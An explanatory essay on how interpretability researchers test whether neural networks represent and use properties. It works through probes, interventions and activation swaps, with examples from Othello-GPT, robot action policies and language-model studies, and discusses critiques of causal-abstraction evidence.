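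Geiger and colleagues use three conditions from earlier work by Jacqueline Harding for saying that an internal state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. For example, a misted-up meter might set the robot's "power" state to "on" while the power is off, so the robot presses without effect.

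### Probes, changes and swaps

The weakest method is probing. A network's activations are the numbers its units compute for a given input, and a probe is a small separate program that learns to predict some variable from them. Suppose a probe uses the robot's activations to predict whether the power is on, and its predictions are correct in 95% of episodes. The lamp also matches the power in 95% of episodes, so a robot that registered only the lamp would give the same result. The researcher should check the episodes in which the lamp and power disagree, where a probe that depends on the lamp would always be wrong. Even a perfect score would only show that the activations contain the information, not that the robot uses it.

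To test whether a model uses an internal state, researchers change the activations and watch the output. If shifting the "power" state towards "on" makes the robot press, something they changed affects pressing. But that may be something other than the "power" state, such as a state that registers the lamp.

A swap is more demanding because it compares the network with a proposed causal model. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one internal state from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. The proposed model predicts the result. Suppose that in the first run the power is off, the lamp is dark and the robot stays still. The table shows what the robot should do after the state is copied in.

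| Second episode | If the state stands for the power | If the state stands for the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Power on, lamp lit | Press | Stay still or press, depending on nothing but the lamp: press |
| Power on, lamp dark | Press | Stay still |
| Power off, lamp lit | Stay still | Press |

The first swap can't tell the two possibilities apart, because the robot should press in either case. The other two swaps can, because the lamp and the power don't match in the second episode.

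A state that stored only the command to press would also pass these tests. To rule this out, the researcher can give a different instruction in the first episode, such as to press only when the power is off, to check the button without opening the door. Copying in a "power on" state from an ordinary episode should then stop the robot from pressing, while copying in a command to press should not.

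Researchers usually report the percentage of swaps after which the network's output matches the proposed model's prediction. A perfect score for all pairs of inputs is evidence of causal abstraction, which means that interventions on a detailed model and a coarser one have matching effects.

### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million random legal games. It received only lists of moves, with no board and no rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. When the researchers removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate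 was still 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised the games.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which uses only weighted sums of the activations, was wrong about at least 20% of squares. A more flexible probe was wrong about only 1.7% at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of squares when applied to an untrained network, so the probe's flexibility alone could not explain the 1.7% error rate.

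Next, they altered the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They did this in several successive layers, because later layers otherwise partly restored the original board. After the change, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones. Without the change, they would have averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the altered board. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The network's internal board therefore affected its predictions in much the same way as a real board determines which moves are legal.

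Neel Nanda and colleagues followed this up in 2023 and found, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), that the network records whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, not whether it is black or white. The first linear probes failed because they tested for colour. Since the players alternate, a black disc belongs to the current player on one move and to the opponent on the next. A linear probe for ownership works, and a simple linear change to the activations alters the predicted moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models and concluded that all of them learn the board's layout.

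It is less clear how general the network's rules are. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the network first updates its internal representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. The paper looks for individual neurons that follow rules of the game. A network built from such neurons might have many separate rules for trapping a line of discs, each for particular squares and directions, rather than one general rule. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the test with the missing opening makes a look-up table implausible. But that test doesn't exclude many local rules, because the network could have learned each one from games with other openings.

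### Inside robot policies

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a robot policy's activations contain information about what a movement would do. They used OpenVLA-OFT in a simulated task with two mugs. At 404 moments, they had the simulator carry out 32 short sequences of movements. They trained probes on the activations and the movements to predict how far each mug would move.

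A probe that gave a movement the same effect in every situation explained 80% to 95% of the variation in the mugs' movements. A probe in which the effect could depend on the activations explained 90% to 98%. The activations therefore contain some information about how a movement's effects depend on the situation. But the researchers fitted the probes to the simulator's results, so some of the information about effects may be in the probes and not in the policy.

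Jeong and colleagues also tried to control the white mug's height. Pushing the activations in the direction suggested by the probe alone changed the height by a median of 2.1 mm. When they chose the direction by also accounting for how the policy turns activations into movements, a push of the same size changed the height by 12.9 mm. So a probe may find a direction that is good for reading a quantity but gives poor control over it.

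In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a policy's activations during one task, then inserted them during another task with a different scene and instruction. They reasoned that if the activations represented the task itself, the policy would adapt its movements to the new scene. Instead, π0.5 followed the recorded path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. In a test with a physical arm, the researchers moved the target 10 to 15 cm after recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position, where it picked up the wrong block or closed its gripper on air.

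This result fits the failures on LIBERO-PRO, where policies reached for an object's usual place. But it is weaker evidence about understanding than Grant and colleagues suggest. In π0.5, they overwrote activations in the part of the network that generates movements. Any controller must at some stage turn "the cup" into a position, and copying activations from after that stage will reproduce the old movement even if the policy had found the cup by sight. A better test would copy only an earlier state that represents the goal and check whether the arm goes to the object's new position.

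Grant and colleagues also found that all five language-using policies they tested encode the instruction, but four give it less weight than the image when the scene makes the task obvious. The instruction then has little effect on behaviour, even though the policy encodes it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cautions that changing the words can still affect a policy's internal computation and predicted movement, even when the policy could complete the task from the image alone.

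### When a swap succeeds too easily

To swap a "power" state, researchers first need a map that identifies it among the activations. They usually train this map, because networks tend to spread a variable over many units. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a map that can take any form can align almost any network with almost any algorithm for the same task. The main conditions are that the network is large enough and solves the task, and that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can lead to every possible output.

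Suppose the lamp-following robot's camera also shows a power meter, which has no effect on what the robot does. If the activations preserve the whole image, a sufficiently flexible map can compute the meter's reading from them and label it "power". It can then translate any change in this label into activations that make the robot press or stay still. The swaps succeed because the map supplies a link between the meter's reading and the robot's action that the robot itself lacks.

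Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, even when the network can't do the task. They used sentences like "Ann and Bo found a key, and Bo gave it to", which a language model should complete with "Ann". The proposed algorithm used the order of the names. With a flexible map, swaps matched the algorithm 100% of the time in untrained networks. But the map did badly on test sentences with names it hadn't been trained on.

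Restricting researchers to linear maps helps, but it may not be enough. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, invented a rule under which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman are". Although the language model Pythia-1b doesn't follow this rule, they found a linear map that made it appear to. The model's activations had one direction that separated masculine from feminine subjects and another that controlled the verb. The map linked the two, so swapping "gender" changed the verb.

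The same paper examined a more plausible case, in which Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers and supposedly stores whether to carry a one. When the researchers swapped the state they had found, the tens digit changed as expected. But removing the two dimensions that contained this state lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that the model hardly needed them for addition, though other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a missing one.

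Defenders of these methods have replied to such criticisms. In an earlier dispute, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that a swap can create an illusion by using a direction that normally has no effect on the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along such a direction. Geiger and colleagues accept the 2025 theorem. They also accept that a network aligned by a contrived map implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map gives researchers control over the network. But they deny that every such alignment is a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new kinds of input. They cite 2025 work in which variables found with linear maps helped to do this.

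They add that contrived maps are hard to learn, which is only partly right, because flexible maps worked perfectly on the sentences about Ann and Bo. But those maps failed on new names, which supports the main reply. Someone who claims to have found a robot's power state should therefore fit the map in some rooms, test it in others, and try the same procedure on an untrained network.

### Matching claims to evidence

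In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often make claims at a higher level of Pearl's causal hierarchy than their evidence supports. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What occurs together | A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | The layer contains information about refusal | Whether the layer produces refusal |
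| What an intervention would do | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal in the conditions tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, or works against new attacks |
| What would have happened otherwise | A particular change would have made the model refuse a request that it answered | The change would have worked in that case | Whether it would work for other requests |

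They consider claims at the highest level largely unverifiable without controlled data. This seems too pessimistic about single cases. A researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas nobody can go back and withhold a drug from a patient who has already taken it. However, the rerun can't establish whether the researcher has labeled that activation correctly.

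All three rows also concern what causes the model's output. Researchers may be able to answer every question in the hierarchy about a robot's network even if the robot relies entirely on a correlation between lamp and power.

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examines whether papers in this field state the assumptions behind their causal claims. One such assumption is that a swap that changes the output shows the route the model normally uses, which is true only if the swap has not activated some other route. None of the ten papers in the first audit had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. In a second audit of 30 papers, two people also found no such section, but they read only abstracts and basic publication details, which would be unlikely to show one.

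The second audit also found that between 19 and 26 papers used a success score to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions the claim required. The range reflects disagreements between the two readers. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, not at random, so these figures are not estimates for the whole field. They respond to the objection that interpretability is engineering and not causal science by saying that researchers who take this view can avoid causal language.

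### Would a patchwork of rules count?

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish three kinds of understanding. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had an internal feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers amplified this feature, the model mentioned the bridge even in answers about food. Understanding the state of the world means linking such features into facts and keeping track of changes. Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a rule that connects them.

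The evidence offered for the third kind comes from networks that first memorise their training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly succeed on new ones. These networks often become simpler inside at the same time. However, a simple rule need not be causal. The rule "a low barometer reading means a storm is coming" connects many observations, but no one could use it to predict what would happen if they moved the needle.

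Beckmann and Queloz also stress that language models use different mechanisms in parallel for the same task. They conclude that any understanding in these models is very unlike human understanding, and that researchers should study how the models work instead of asking for a yes-or-no answer about whether they understand. This mixture of mechanisms makes a test of understanding harder to interpret, because a model may contain a general rule that doesn't determine its answer in a given case.

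Suppose a robot has eight separate rules for the door's motor, one for each one-volt band between 20 and 28 volts, and each rule correctly makes it press. If the claim is about what the robot does, there is little reason to deny that it understands how the door depends on the voltage across this range. Woodward requires the relation to hold under interventions, but he doesn't require the robot to store it as a single rule, and people's practical knowledge can be piecemeal too.

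But a patchwork has drawbacks. If temperature also matters and the robot divides it into five bands, it may need 40 rules, and learning one doesn't help it learn another. The robot also has no common reason for pressing at 21 and 27 volts, so it may be unable to explain why the door opens at both. These drawbacks matter for claims about what the robot represents or can explain.

A patchwork is also harder to test, because each band needs its own trials. If examining the network shows where one rule gives way to the next, the tester can add trials at those boundaries, where two rules might conflict or neither might apply.
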